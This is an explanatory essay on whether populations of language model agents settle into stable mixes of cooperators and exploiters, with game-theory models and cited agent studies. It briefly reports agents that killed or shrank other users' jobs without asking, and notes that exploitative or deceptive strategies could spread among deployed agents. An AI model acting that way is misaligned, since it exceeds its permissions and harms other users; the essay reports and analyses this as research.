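# Do populations of language model agents settle into stable mixes of cooperators and exploiters?

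## Cooperation, exploitation and selection among language model agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it receives. A language model agent is such a program given a goal, standing instructions and tools for acting. People use these agents for errands, bookings and programming, so agents working for different people interact. A cooperator is an agent whose strategy gives up some immediate gain for a larger joint gain, either always or on condition that others do the same. An exploiter is an agent whose strategy gains by taking from cooperators without returning the benefit; in games among larger groups, it is usually called a free rider. Users and developers notice which agents do well and copy them. This copying might lead to a lasting mix of cooperators and exploiters, a population of only one kind, or a population that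 never stops changing. Evolutionary game theory studies which outcome to expect by modeling mathematically how successful strategies spread.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share one API (an interface through which programs request a service) that accepts a limited number of requests in a given time. Each assistant can hold back or take all it can get for its user. If too many take all they can, the API throttles requests and every user waits longer. The assistants do not know one another and have no channel for agreeing on a norm. They also make decisions too fast for a person to approve each one, so a user effectively controls only the policy, a general instruction that the assistant carries out alone.

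Something like this has already happened. Willis and colleagues point to crawlers, programs that collect training data for language models, which knocked some small code-hosting sites offline by competing to download from them. GitHub, a far larger host, is rebuilding its platform to handle a load that LeMagIT's *Face à la surcharge de l’IA agentique, GitHub accélère la réarchitecture* (2026) attributes to AI agents. Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* reports that the company began to expand its capacity tenfold in October 2025 and had concluded by February 2026 that it needed to prepare for thirty times its scale. Tsai's *GitHub Outage* (2026) reproduces a statement in which GitHub's Vlad Fedorov attributes the nearly eight-hour outage of 17 August 2026 to a failure to add capacity before demand outgrew it: monthly commits (saved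 changes to code) had risen from 1.4 to 2.9 billion since April. None of this establishes that GitHub has a problem with exploiters, because growth in the number of agents can make a service run out of capacity even if every agent behaves considerately.

Experiments suggest the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one job to finish and chose between two simulated servers. At the last decision of one test, nine agents still had a job to place, and the larger server had room for six and the smaller for two. All nine had read a record showing that the larger server, which had been down until recently, was working again. With the model Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose the larger server in all 24 runs, so six jobs were completed when eight could have been. This was crowding, and no agent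 benefited from it, since any one of them would have done better by choosing the other server.

Exploitation is harder to identify in the shared budget that *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied. Agents working for four to sixteen researchers drew on one allowance of computing tokens, which was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another reached 30 percent of the best achievable value, while a single agent serving everybody reached 64 percent. The lower scores of larger teams were associated with agents that never acted and with spending on jobs that nobody finished. Agents built on some other models killed or shrank other users' jobs without asking, which looks like exploitation, but episodes with such interference usually scored higher for the group than episodes of the same scenario without it. A poor collective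 result therefore does not prove that agents are exploiting one another, and taking from a neighbour is not always exploitation. Telling these cases apart requires a setting in which the gains from giving and taking are exact.

### The games

The standard setting of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below go to the player who picks the row.

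| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting gives a player 5 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects, while cooperating gives 3 and 0 respectively. Defecting is better in both cases, so two players who care only about their own payoff and will never meet again both defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse for a pair than steady cooperation, because their combined payoff is 5 per round instead of 6.

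Repetition changes this, because a player can make its next move depend on the last one. The strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the other player did in the previous round. Malik (2020) recounts in *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it won a tournament of fourteen entries held by Robert Axelrod in 1980. Following the mathematician Karl Sigmund, Malik also calculates how constant defection fares against it. After each round the pair plays another with probability w, so a match lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. An agent that always defects gets 5 from tit for tat in the first round and 1 in every later round, which averages 5(1 − w) + w, or 5 − 4w, per round. A second tit for tat player would get 3 per round. Constant defection is therefore the worse reply to tit for tat when w exceeds one half, that is, when matches last more than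 two rounds on average. At w = 0.9, when the average match lasts ten rounds, the defector gets 1.4 per round against 3.

The argument requires that the same players meet again and can tell what the other did last time, but it does not require goodwill. The anonymous assistants on the shared service do not satisfy this requirement.

In the donor game, one player can give up some of its own payoff so that another gains a larger amount, and the pairs change from round to round. The recipient may never meet the donor again, so cooperation has to depend on reputation, with donors giving to players they know have given before.

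In the public goods game, each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot, which grows by a fixed factor and is then split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. With four players and a factor of two, each unit contributed returns two units to the group but only half a unit to the contributor, so each player gains by free riding even though the group does best when everyone contributes. The shared service most resembles this last game, with restraint as the contribution and a responsive service as the pot.

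### What evolves when the agent is a language model

Evolutionary theory tracks types rather than individuals, where a type is the heritable description of an agent that selection acts on. An animal's type is its genes, but researchers have defined a language model agent's type in different ways. *CoopEval* (2026) treats whole models as the competing types, so a population inherits a set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) keeps the weights the same and varies the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before any request. Willis and colleagues define a type as a model paired with an attitude, either Collective or Selfish. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) use a strategy that each agent writes in ordinary language.

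The choice matters because a type does not necessarily determine behaviour. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, each model writes hundreds of strategies under each attitude and turns them into program code. A user who imitates a more successful peer adopts the peer's model and attitude, then draws a new program from the pool for that combination. In the public goods game, the programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote under the Collective attitude cooperated 68 percent of the time, averaged over every possible history of a short four-player game, compared with 39 percent for those that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote under the same attitude. The number of Collective prompts can therefore be a misleading measure of the number of cooperators.

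Evolution needs variation, transmission and selection, and Vallinder and Hughes argue that agents in actual use have all three. Agents vary because their base models and prompts differ. Descriptions pass from an earlier model to a later one, or from one agent to another as text. Users and companies favour the agents that carry out their tasks more effectively. In an experiment on this process, a "generation" can represent the moment when users with poorly performing agents switch to others, or when a provider replaces the model or prompt behind them. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that, in reality, these changes do not all happen at the same time.

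Cultural transmission, in which agents copy strategies through text, is less exact than genetic copying. A model that reads a successful strategy and writes its own version may change it, and the changes may lean in one direction. If agents grow more generous from one generation to the next, the reason may be that generous agents earned more and so had more imitators, or that the model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes a neutral condition to help separate these explanations. In that condition, prompts change but selection does not operate, so selection cannot be the cause of any trend that appears.

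A type's fitness is the payoff that determines how often others copy it. On the shared service, it would be something like the number of jobs an assistant finishes for its user, to the extent that the user notices and tells others. Fitness is distinct from the population's welfare, and it changes with the mix of types. An exploiter gains from cooperators, so its payoff falls as they disappear. In *CoopEval*, some models do well relative to the rest in the original, varied population, then lose their lead as the population changes. It is doubtful how much of a real user's choice such a number captures. Willis and colleagues model imitation as depending on payoff alone and acknowledge that this leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs.

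### Stability and change

A population may hold out against newcomers or it may not, and the biologists' term for a strategy that holds out is evolutionarily stable strategy: once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in the early 1970s. Write E(s, m) for the average payoff to an agent that plays strategy s against an agent that plays m. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m,

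E(s, s) > E(m, s),

or else

E(s, s) = E(m, s) and E(s, m) > E(m, m).

There are two lines because a rare newcomer meets almost only residents. If it earns less against them than they earn against one another, it dwindles. If it earns exactly as much, the outcome depends on the few meetings with other newcomers, and residents have to earn more against newcomers than newcomers earn against one another.

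In a single prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is evolutionarily stable, because a defector earns 1 against another defector and a cooperator earns 0. In the repeated game with w = 0.9, constant defection also keeps out tit for tat, which earns 0.9 per round against a defector, while defectors earn 1 against each other. Tit for tat also keeps out defectors, since it earns 3 per round against itself and a defector earns only 1.4 against it. Yet tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because it and unconditional cooperation both earn 3 against either strategy. Unconditional cooperators can therefore spread by chance, and once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them and return. Vallinder and Hughes describe the same weakness in the donor game, where indiscriminate givers can spread among players who give only to the deserving, after which free riders can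 return. A population could in principle repeat this cycle for a long time.

The definition settles whether a rare newcomer gets in. For what happens while several types are common, theorists use the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978:

x_i' = x_i[(Ax)_i − x·Ax]

Here x_i is the share of type i in the population, x is the list of all shares, which add up to 1, and x_i' is the rate at which x_i is changing. A is a table of payoffs, and its entry in row i and column j is what type i earns on average against type j. (Ax)_i is then the average payoff of type i when its partners come at random from the population, and x·Ax is the average payoff of the whole population, with each type weighted by its share. The bracket is positive when a type earns more than the population average, so its share grows, and negative when it earns less, so its share shrinks. The x_i in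 front makes growth proportional to the type's current share, because a more common type has more members to copy. It also keeps a share of zero at zero, so the equation never introduces a new type. With language models, A has to come from observation, and *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) fills it with the average payoffs from actual games between agents with different personas.

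Using the numbers above, with w still at 0.9, let x be the share of tit for tat players and let the rest always defect. Tit for tat earns 3x + 0.9(1 − x) on average, and defectors earn 1.4x + (1 − x). If half the population plays tit for tat, those players earn 1.95 while defectors earn 1.2, so tit for tat spreads. If only 5 percent play it, they earn 1.005 while defectors earn 1.02, so tit for tat dies out. The two payoffs are equal when x is 1/17, just under 6 percent. A population at exactly that share would stay there, but the slightest disturbance would move it toward all tit for tat or all defection. The population is therefore bistable, meaning that either type can take over, depending on which side of the threshold the population starts.

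Malik presents the version with unconditional cooperators added, for matches that are long enough. The outcome again depends on whether the share of tit for tat players is above a threshold. Below it, the population ends up all defectors. Above it, the defectors die out, leaving a mix of tit for tat players and some unconditional cooperators, in which neither type exploits the other.

### Three results that look like a mix

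Willis and colleagues report that 40 percent of the agents had the Collective attitude at the end of their simulations of the public goods game with groups of four. Different processes can produce a figure like this.

A stable mix is a state with several types present, to which their shares return after a small disturbance. Payoffs keep the mix stable because a type that becomes too common earns less than the other, so its share shrinks. For example, if the mix is stable at 40 percent cooperators and their share rises to 45 percent, it falls back to 40. Under the replicator equation, both types earn the same at the resting point, since otherwise the share of one would be growing.

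A mix may also persist because selection steadily removes one type while new examples of it keep appearing, as users experiment with prompts or a provider ships a new default. Suppose that cooperators lose a twentieth of their number in each generation, and that one agent in 400 becomes a cooperator by chance. Cooperators then settle at about 5 percent of the population, where losses equal arrivals. Theorists call this mutation–selection balance. If the arrivals stopped, this mix would disappear, whereas a stable mix would remain.

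The share of cooperators may also be an average over populations that each contain only one type. If 40 of 100 simulation runs end with only cooperators and 60 with only exploiters, the mean share of cooperators is 40 percent, even though no final population contains both types. Small populations are prone to this because chance alone can lead one type to replace all others, which is called fixation. Examining each run separately shows whether its population is mixed.

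The last reading is unlikely for the 40 percent that Willis and colleagues report. Their figure is a mean over 100 runs with a standard error of about one percentage point. The standard error would have been nearly five points if each run had ended close to all Collective or all Selfish. Choosing between the other two readings is harder. In each generation, every agent has a 0.25 percent chance of a random change of model and the same chance of a random change of attitude. These changes are enough to keep any run from ending with only one type, and we cannot tell from a mean share how much of the mix is due to them and how much to the payoffs.

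If payoffs hold the mix of cooperators and exploiters in place, banning exploiters from a shared service would help only for a while, because new ones would find plenty of cooperators to exploit. The operator would have to change the payoffs, for instance by charging for heavy use. If exploiters do worse than cooperators and persist only because new ones keep arriving, checking new prompts and defaults before release may be enough. If cooperators do worse, they last only as long as somebody keeps introducing them. If populations end up with a single type, the outcome depends on how each population starts and on chance early on, so a user's results depend mostly on which population their assistant happens to join.

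*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) warns that if deceptive strategies consistently win, agents in use might drift towards exploitation whatever their original objectives. This can happen without any user wanting it, as long as each user switches to whichever assistant did best for someone else. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, once only exploiters remain, each will earn 1 per round, whereas cooperators would have earned 3 each.

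## When evolutionary theory predicts a lasting mix

The payoffs of a single prisoner's dilemma lead to a population of exploiters, but other payoffs can lead to other outcomes. When members of two types meet in random pairs, four payoffs are enough to work out the outcome. A cooperator earns *a* against another cooperator and *b* against an exploiter, while an exploiter earns *c* against a cooperator and *d* against another exploiter. Each can be the payoff of one round or the total of a long match. With language models, researchers have to find these payoffs by letting agents play, but the conclusions do not depend on where the payoffs come from. The conclusions also do not depend on genes. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, applies the replicator equation to social learning as well as to inheritance.

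### Four outcomes for two types

If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and an exploiter earns cx + d(1 − x). With only two types, the replicator equation becomes

x' = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

The bracket is the cooperators' average payoff minus the exploiters'. The factor in front of it is positive whenever both types are present, so the sign of the bracket determines which type grows. As x goes from 0 to 1, the bracket changes linearly from b − d to a − c. It therefore crosses zero at most once and, leaving ties aside, its signs at the two ends determine the outcome.

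| | a > c: exploiters cannot invade cooperators | c > a: exploiters can invade cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| **b > d: cooperators can invade exploiters** | Cooperators take over | Stable mix |
| **d > b: cooperators cannot invade exploiters** | Bistability | Exploiters take over |

A stable mix needs both c > a and b > d, which means that each type earns more than the other when it is rare. The resting point is where the bracket equals zero:

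x* = (b − d)/(b + c − a − d).

EvoLudo's *Well-mixed populations*, part of an online collection of simulations, gives the same formula in prisoner's dilemma notation, (S − P)/(T + S − R − P). The formula also gives the threshold in the bistable case, where the population moves away from x*. Only differences between payoffs matter, as EvoLudo's *2×2 games* notes, so raising every agent's payoff by the same amount does not change the mix.

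In a single prisoner's dilemma, the temptation c is greater than the reward a, as a stable mix requires. But a cooperator that meets an exploiter gets the sucker's payoff b, which is less than the payoff d it would have got by defecting, so cooperators cannot spread when they are rare. Cooperators and exploiters can last side by side only if cooperating with an exploiter yields a higher payoff than defecting against it.

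The snowdrift game has this property. Two drivers are stuck at a snowdrift, and both can get home if either shovels. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) gives both players a benefit if anyone shovels and splits the cost if both do. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 2, each driver earns 3 if both shovel. If only one shovels, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 4. If neither shovels, both earn 0. So a = 3, b = 2, c = 4 and d = 0, and the formula gives x* = 2/3.

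If the share of cooperators rises from two thirds to three quarters, cooperators earn 2.75 on average and exploiters earn 3, so the share falls back. If it drops to one half, cooperators earn 2.5 and exploiters earn 2, so the share rises again. The mix is therefore stable at two thirds, but everyone then earns about 2.67, less than the 3 that everyone would earn if all cooperated. Doebeli and Hauert class the game as a social dilemma for this reason.

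The general formula for the share of cooperators is 1 − cost/(2 × benefit − cost). With the benefit still at 4, a cost of 1 gives 86 percent cooperators and a cost of 3 gives 40 percent. Once the cost exceeds the benefit, shovelling alone is worse than staying stuck, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and cooperators disappear.

By the same arithmetic, removing some exploiters raises the share of cooperators only temporarily, while charging exploiters for every meeting moves the resting point. Suppose the operator of a service with the payoffs 3, 2, 4 and 0 bans half of the exploiters. The share of cooperators jumps to 80 percent, but exploiters now earn 3.2 and cooperators 2.8, so the population drifts back to two thirds cooperators. If the operator instead charges exploiters 0.5 per meeting, they earn 3.5 against a cooperator and −0.5 against each other. The resting point then rises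 to 83 percent cooperators, and a charge of 1 would eliminate exploiters.

Tit for tat against constant defection is in the opposite corner of the table. Over a match of exactly ten rounds, with the usual payoffs, two tit for tat players earn 30 each. Against a defector, tit for tat earns 9 and the defector 14, and two defectors earn 10 each. Since a > c and d > b, the game is bistable. The formula gives x* = 1/17, so reciprocators, agents that cooperate on condition that others do, take over if they start above about 6 percent of the population, the same threshold as when matches last ten rounds on average. For a match of n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is a third of the population for three rounds, a seventh for five and about 1 percent for fifty. Longer matches lower the threshold, but the two types don't coexist at any match length.

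The calculation also includes only two types, and the reciprocators' victory over constant defection in ten rounds would not last if a third type arrived that knew which round was the last. Such an agent can play tit for tat for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 32 against a tit for tat player instead of 30. When many agents do this, defecting in the ninth round as well becomes advantageous, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. García and van Veelen (2018) conclude in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the number of rounds has to be uncertain if cooperation is to be an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by switching strategy alone.

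### A public good with a threshold

Larger groups can also sustain a mix, but not in the four-player public goods game where the pot doubles. A contributor in that game loses half a unit whatever the other three players do, so eventually only free riders remain. A mix can last only if contributing is worth more to the contributor in some groups than in others.

A threshold has this effect. Suppose four agents share a service that stays responsive if at least two of them hold back. A responsive service adds k to each agent's payoff, holding back subtracts 1 from the agent's own payoff, and restraint by a third or fourth agent adds no further benefit. This may be closer to a real rate limit than the doubling pot is, since requests below the limit don't slow anyone down.

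An agent's own restraint makes a difference only if exactly one of the other three holds back. If none of them does, one more is not enough, and if two do, the service works anyway. When the agents come at random from a population in which a share q contributes, the probability that exactly one of three contributes is 3q(1 − q)²: there are three agents it could be, it contributes with probability q, and each of the other two abstains with probability 1 − q. Contributing therefore pays when

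3q(1 − q)²k > 1.

The probability is small when contributors are rare or common, and peaks at 4/9 when a third of the population contributes. With k = 2, the left side never exceeds 8/9, so free riders earn more however many agents contribute, and there is no mixed state. Contributing can earn more than free riding only if the service is worth more than 2.25 to each agent.

With k = 3, contributors and free riders earn the same at two points, near 16 percent and near 55 percent contributors. Between these points contributors earn more, so their share grows. Outside this range free riders earn more, so a share of contributors above 55 percent falls back toward that point, and a share below 16 percent falls to zero. The textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* gives a general test: a mixed state is stable if an increase in one type's share raises that type's payoff less than it raises the other's.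 It adds that there can be several stable and unstable points at once, which the straight line of the two-player game does not allow.

At the stable mix, about 76 percent of groups of four have the at least two contributors they need. In the remaining groups, the service fails and any lone contributor gets nothing in return. Contributors and free riders both earn about 1.73 on average, less than the 2 each would earn if everybody contributed.

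This mix is less secure than the one in the snowdrift game. Snowdrift players return to two thirds cooperators from any starting point that includes both types, but the contributors here return to 55 percent only if their share stays above 16 percent. If a provider shipped a default that made most agents free riders overnight, then withdrew it but left users to imitate one another, contributors might never recover. The prediction is also sensitive to the value of the service. With k = 4 the stable mix is at 64 percent and the threshold at 10 percent, and with k = 2 everyone ends up free riding. An observer who overestimated k by half could therefore predict a majority of contributors in a population where they will disappear.

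### Why a repeated game may never settle

Unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among tit for tat players, because the two earn the same as long as nobody defects. Biologists call this neutral drift, and it can allow defectors to return.

In the ten-round game, a defector earns 14 from a tit for tat player and 50 from an unconditional cooperator, while the residents all earn 30 from one another. Drift therefore has to raise the share of unconditional cooperators, z, above 4/9 before a lone defector does better than the residents, because only then is 14(1 − z) + 50z > 30.

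Defectors can invade a population without taking it over. Tit for tat earns 9 from a match with a defector and an unconditional cooperator earns nothing, so as defectors spread, the unconditional cooperators they exploit decline fastest. The exact solution of the replicator equation for these payoffs shows that a few defectors take over the whole population only if unconditional cooperators make up more than 8/9 of it when the defectors arrive. If they make up 60 percent, the defectors' share climbs to about a fifth and then falls to nothing, and tit for tat ends at about 74 percent, up from 40 percent before the invasion. The drift can then start again.

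Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that no strategy with a fixed response to every history is evolutionarily stable in this game. They took this to weaken Axelrod's case that reciprocity is likely to evolve. Many strategies do meet a looser standard, neutral stability, under which a rare newcomer may do as well as the residents but not better. García and van Veelen argue that neutral stability offers little protection. They report that every equilibrium of the repeated game is open to indirect invasion, in which one newcomer drifts in and allows another strategy to enter that could not have done so alone.

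Indirect invasions can also lead a population out of defection. Among agents that always defect, an agent that defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move earns the same as everyone else, so its type can become more common by chance. If it becomes common enough, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies can invade, because agents of the earlier type copy its cooperation and both keep cooperating.

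García and van Veelen tested this by simulating populations of 512 and 1,024 agents. Each strategy was a small machine that moves between internal states in response to the opponent's moves, and mutation could add states without limit. Matches lasted four rounds on average, and each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating per generation. The average payoff repeatedly rose towards the level of mutual cooperation and fell back towards that of mutual defection. Because the theory allows strategies of any complexity, they infer that greater intelligence would not end the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how agents come up with new strategies than on how intelligent they are. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that more capable models will settle into a stable mix.

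The cycle appears even with only three strategies. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* shows that, in finite populations with mutation, the population moves from constant defection to tit for tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. The average over time can be concentrated entirely on tit for tat, even though constant defection is the only one of the three strategies that does strictly better against itself than either alternative does against it. In that case, a population observed at a random moment would probably look like a stable group of reciprocators.

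Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined what drives the cycle in an infinitely large population, where chance plays no part. They assumed endless matches, so the first round doesn't count. If playing tit for tat doesn't lower an agent's payoff, almost every starting population ends up as a mix of tit for tat players and unconditional cooperators, with no defectors. The starting proportions determine the final mix. But tit for tat may lower the payoff, since the agent has to keep track of its opponent. With even a small reduction, unconditional cooperators steadily replace tit for tat players, and defectors eventually take over.

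Mutation changes this result. Toupo and colleagues let one strategy mutate into one other at a fixed rate and tried all six possible directions. Each direction produced regular, self-sustaining cycles for some combinations of the mutation rate and the cost of tit for tat. When tit for tat mutated into unconditional cooperation, other combinations led to constant shares of all three strategies, and still others led to defectors alone. Even where a cycle or constant mix was possible, a population that started with too many defectors ended up with only defectors. The constant mix includes exploiters, but without a steady supply of new unconditional cooperators from mutation, the same payoffs would lead to constant defection.

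A small population may keep fluctuating even when the equations for a large one predict that it will settle. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) shows that random births and deaths can keep a population moving around a point it would otherwise spiral into. The resulting oscillations are coherent enough to look like a cycle caused by the payoffs. A simulation with a few dozen agents that never settles is therefore weak evidence that a large population would never settle.

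When two tit for tat players meet and one defects by accident, they take turns retaliating. In a long match with occasional errors, their average payoff falls from 3 per round to 2.25, the average of the four possible outcomes. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, found that in large populations with rare mutation, errors cause constant defection to win if the only alternatives are tit for tat and unconditional cooperation.

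They then added win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move after a high payoff (T or R) and changes it after a low one (P or S). Two such players recover from a mistake after one round of mutual defection. If one defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns the temptation payoff and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less than win-stay, lose-shift players and cannot accumulate by drift. With all four strategies available, Imhof and colleagues found that win-stay, lose-shift prevails if the benefit of an act of cooperation is more than twice its cost, and that constant defection prevails if the benefit is less than that.

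Near that boundary, they ran one calculation with 10,000 agents, a benefit of exactly twice the cost, and a generous form of tit for tat that forgives a third of all defections. The long-run shares were 46 percent for constant defection and 49 percent for the generous strategy. These are shares of time, not shares of a mixed population. When mutations are this rare, the population almost always consists of a single type, so it is all defectors nearly half the time and all generous reciprocators nearly half the time. An average over one long history can therefore be mistaken for a mix, as can an average over many separate runs.

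*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a reply to the 1987 proof that no fixed strategy is stable, shows that a strategy can be evolutionarily stable if agents always have some chance of error and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Drift depends on similar strategies earning equal payoffs. Errors remove these ties because every pair of agents eventually reaches a situation in which the strategies act differently. Language model agents make errors, so the 1987 proof does not show that their populations must cycle.

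In some repeated games, populations settle into a lasting mix of strategies. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) compared all strategies that need at most two internal states, in a game where players take turns and sometimes make errors. Populations converged on one of three equilibria. Two consisted of uncooperative strategies, and the third was a lasting alliance of several cooperative strategies rather than a mix of cooperators and exploiters.

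### Clusters on networks

All these calculations assume that anyone may meet anyone, but in many populations agents deal mostly with the same few others, and their owners copy the same few acquaintances. Doebeli and Hauert explain that cooperation can spread in a prisoner's dilemma only if cooperators receive more than their proportional share of the help that other cooperators give. When strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, cooperators end up next to other cooperators. Those inside such a cluster help one another, while exploiters take advantage of those at its edge. In the spatial models that Doebeli and Hauert review, the two types can therefore persist together even though a well-mixed population with the same payoffs would lose its cooperators.

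Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, reduced part of this to an inequality. A cooperator pays a cost for each of its neighbours, and each neighbour gets a benefit. If everyone has m neighbours, selection favours cooperators when

benefit/cost > m.

In the model Ohtsuki and colleagues use, one randomly chosen agent at a time disappears, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacant place with a copy of themselves. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are among the competitors. Each has m − 1 neighbours besides the vacant place. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that, when the game has only a small effect on fitness, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among these neighbours than the defector has. The cooperator therefore receives one extra benefit but pays m costs that the defector does not, so it has the advantage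 if the extra benefit is greater than the m costs combined.

With four neighbours, then, an act that lowers the actor's payoff by 1 has to raise the recipient's by more than 4. Simulations of 100 and 500 agents on rings, grids and several kinds of random network agreed well with the rule, though somewhat less well where some agents had many more neighbours than others. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends the approach to networks with strong and weak ties and calculates an effective number of neighbours for them. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) finds that network structure also helps cooperation in a large class of games with more than two players.

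Whether selection favours cooperators depends on how strategies spread as well as on the shape of the network. If an agent compares its neighbours' success with its own and may keep its present strategy, the ratio must exceed m + 2 for selection to favour cooperators. With four neighbours, this raises the required ratio from 4 to 6. This is probably the better model of a user who looks at what acquaintances are running before switching assistants. If instead successful agents reproduce first and their copies replace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperators, whatever the ratio. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) confirms this for every starting arrangement of the two types on networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours.

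"Favours" here means only that a single cooperator among defectors has a better chance of taking over than an agent whose strategy makes no difference to its fitness. In a population of 500, that is any chance above 0.2 percent, so most lone cooperators may still vanish. The inequality is about which type is more likely to replace the other, and it does not show that both will last. The case for lasting coexistence comes from the spatial models with clusters, whose results depend on the payoffs and on how agents update their strategies.

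Networks do not help cooperators in every game, either. In the snowdrift game, a player does better by doing the opposite of its neighbour, which makes it harder for clusters to form. In *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, De Curtò and de Zarzà cite earlier work by Hauert and Doebeli in which spatial structure reduced cooperation in this game.

De Curtò and de Zarzà also placed 40 agents that took advice from a language model on networks and had them play the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Cooperation peaked at 80 percent. In a separate test, an initial tendency to cooperate above roughly 0.35 led to high cooperation and a lower one led to low cooperation, which is bistability rather than a stable mix. The neighbour rule can hardly explain the 80 percent, because agents in one of the networks had six neighbours on average, while cooperating with these payoffs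 gives the other player at most four times what the cooperator gives up. But besides imitating their neighbours, the agents learned from their own payoffs and followed the model's advice, and either may have sustained the cooperation.

### Different types or agents that randomise

Each agent in that experiment has a tendency to cooperate, a number between 0 and 1, rather than a fixed type, and may act differently from one step to the next. An observed mix of cooperation and exploitation therefore doesn't show whether the population contains distinct cooperators and exploiters. In the snowdrift game, two thirds of the agents might always cooperate while the rest always exploit, or every agent might cooperate with a probability of two thirds. Both populations would have the same share of cooperative actions and an average payoff of about 2.67.

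In a derivation from the University of Helsinki, the stable probability for a randomising agent is the one at which its two actions have equal payoffs. The same condition gives the resting point for two pure types, which is why the results agree. The replicator equation for the two actions is also the same in both cases, so it cannot help to distinguish randomising agents from a mix of pure types.

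Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, asked whether a finite population would end up as a mix of pure types or consist entirely of agents that randomise. They used the hawk–dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource and a hawk takes it from a dove but does badly against another hawk. The payoffs rank in the same order as in the snowdrift game, with doves as the cooperators. The population contained pure hawks, pure doves and randomisers that played each action half the time, which was the equilibrium in their example. In an infinite population, if hawks and doves are equally common, the mix stays the same whatever the share of randomisers. In a finite population, chance changes that share until either the randomisers or the pure types are gone.

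Chance favours the randomisers, but not overwhelmingly. If the three types start in equal numbers, the randomisers have about a 51 percent probability of taking over, according to a formula derived by Nunn and colleagues, compared with 33 percent if no type had an advantage. For large populations, this probability does not depend on population size. Their simulations with 2,000 agents agreed with the formula.

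If the randomisers lose, the remaining mix of hawks and doves lasts a very long time. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, note that a finite population without mutation always ends with a single type under the Moran process, in which one agent at a time is copied with probability proportional to its fitness and the copy replaces another agent at random. Even a stable mix ends this way, but Nunn and colleagues find that the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents when payoffs hold the types in balance, and only linearly when they do not. In a large population with balancing payoffs, the mix is therefore permanent for practical purposes.

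New types can still upset a mix of pure hawks and doves. A single randomiser that appears in the mix has a small chance of taking over, roughly inversely proportional to population size, whereas pure types have almost no chance of displacing established randomisers. Nunn and colleagues would expect randomisers to predominate in the long run if mutation produced only these three types. When they let agents play hawk with any probability, populations could instead keep two types for a long time, one playing hawk more often than the equilibrium rate and the other less often.

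The equivalence between the two kinds of population also fails when agents do not meet at random, as García and van Veelen point out. On a network, clustering protects pure cooperators, but not agents that each cooperate two thirds of the time, because their neighbours still defect a third of the time.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single prompt can easily produce an agent that randomises between cooperating and exploiting. Records of the same agents over several games can distinguish these randomisers from pure types, which always make the same choice. Suppose 100 agents play ten games each and cooperate two-thirds of the time overall. If all are pure types, about 67 will have cooperated in every game and the rest in none. If all are identical randomisers, most will have cooperated between five and eight times, and fewer than two in a hundred will have done so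 every time. The difference matters to an operator who bans every agent that exploits someone in a given round. The ban removes the exploiters from a population of pure types, at least until new ones spread. If the agents are identical randomisers, it removes about a third of them at random, and the rest still exploit a third of the time.

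## What cooperative and aggressive strategies written by models earn against each other

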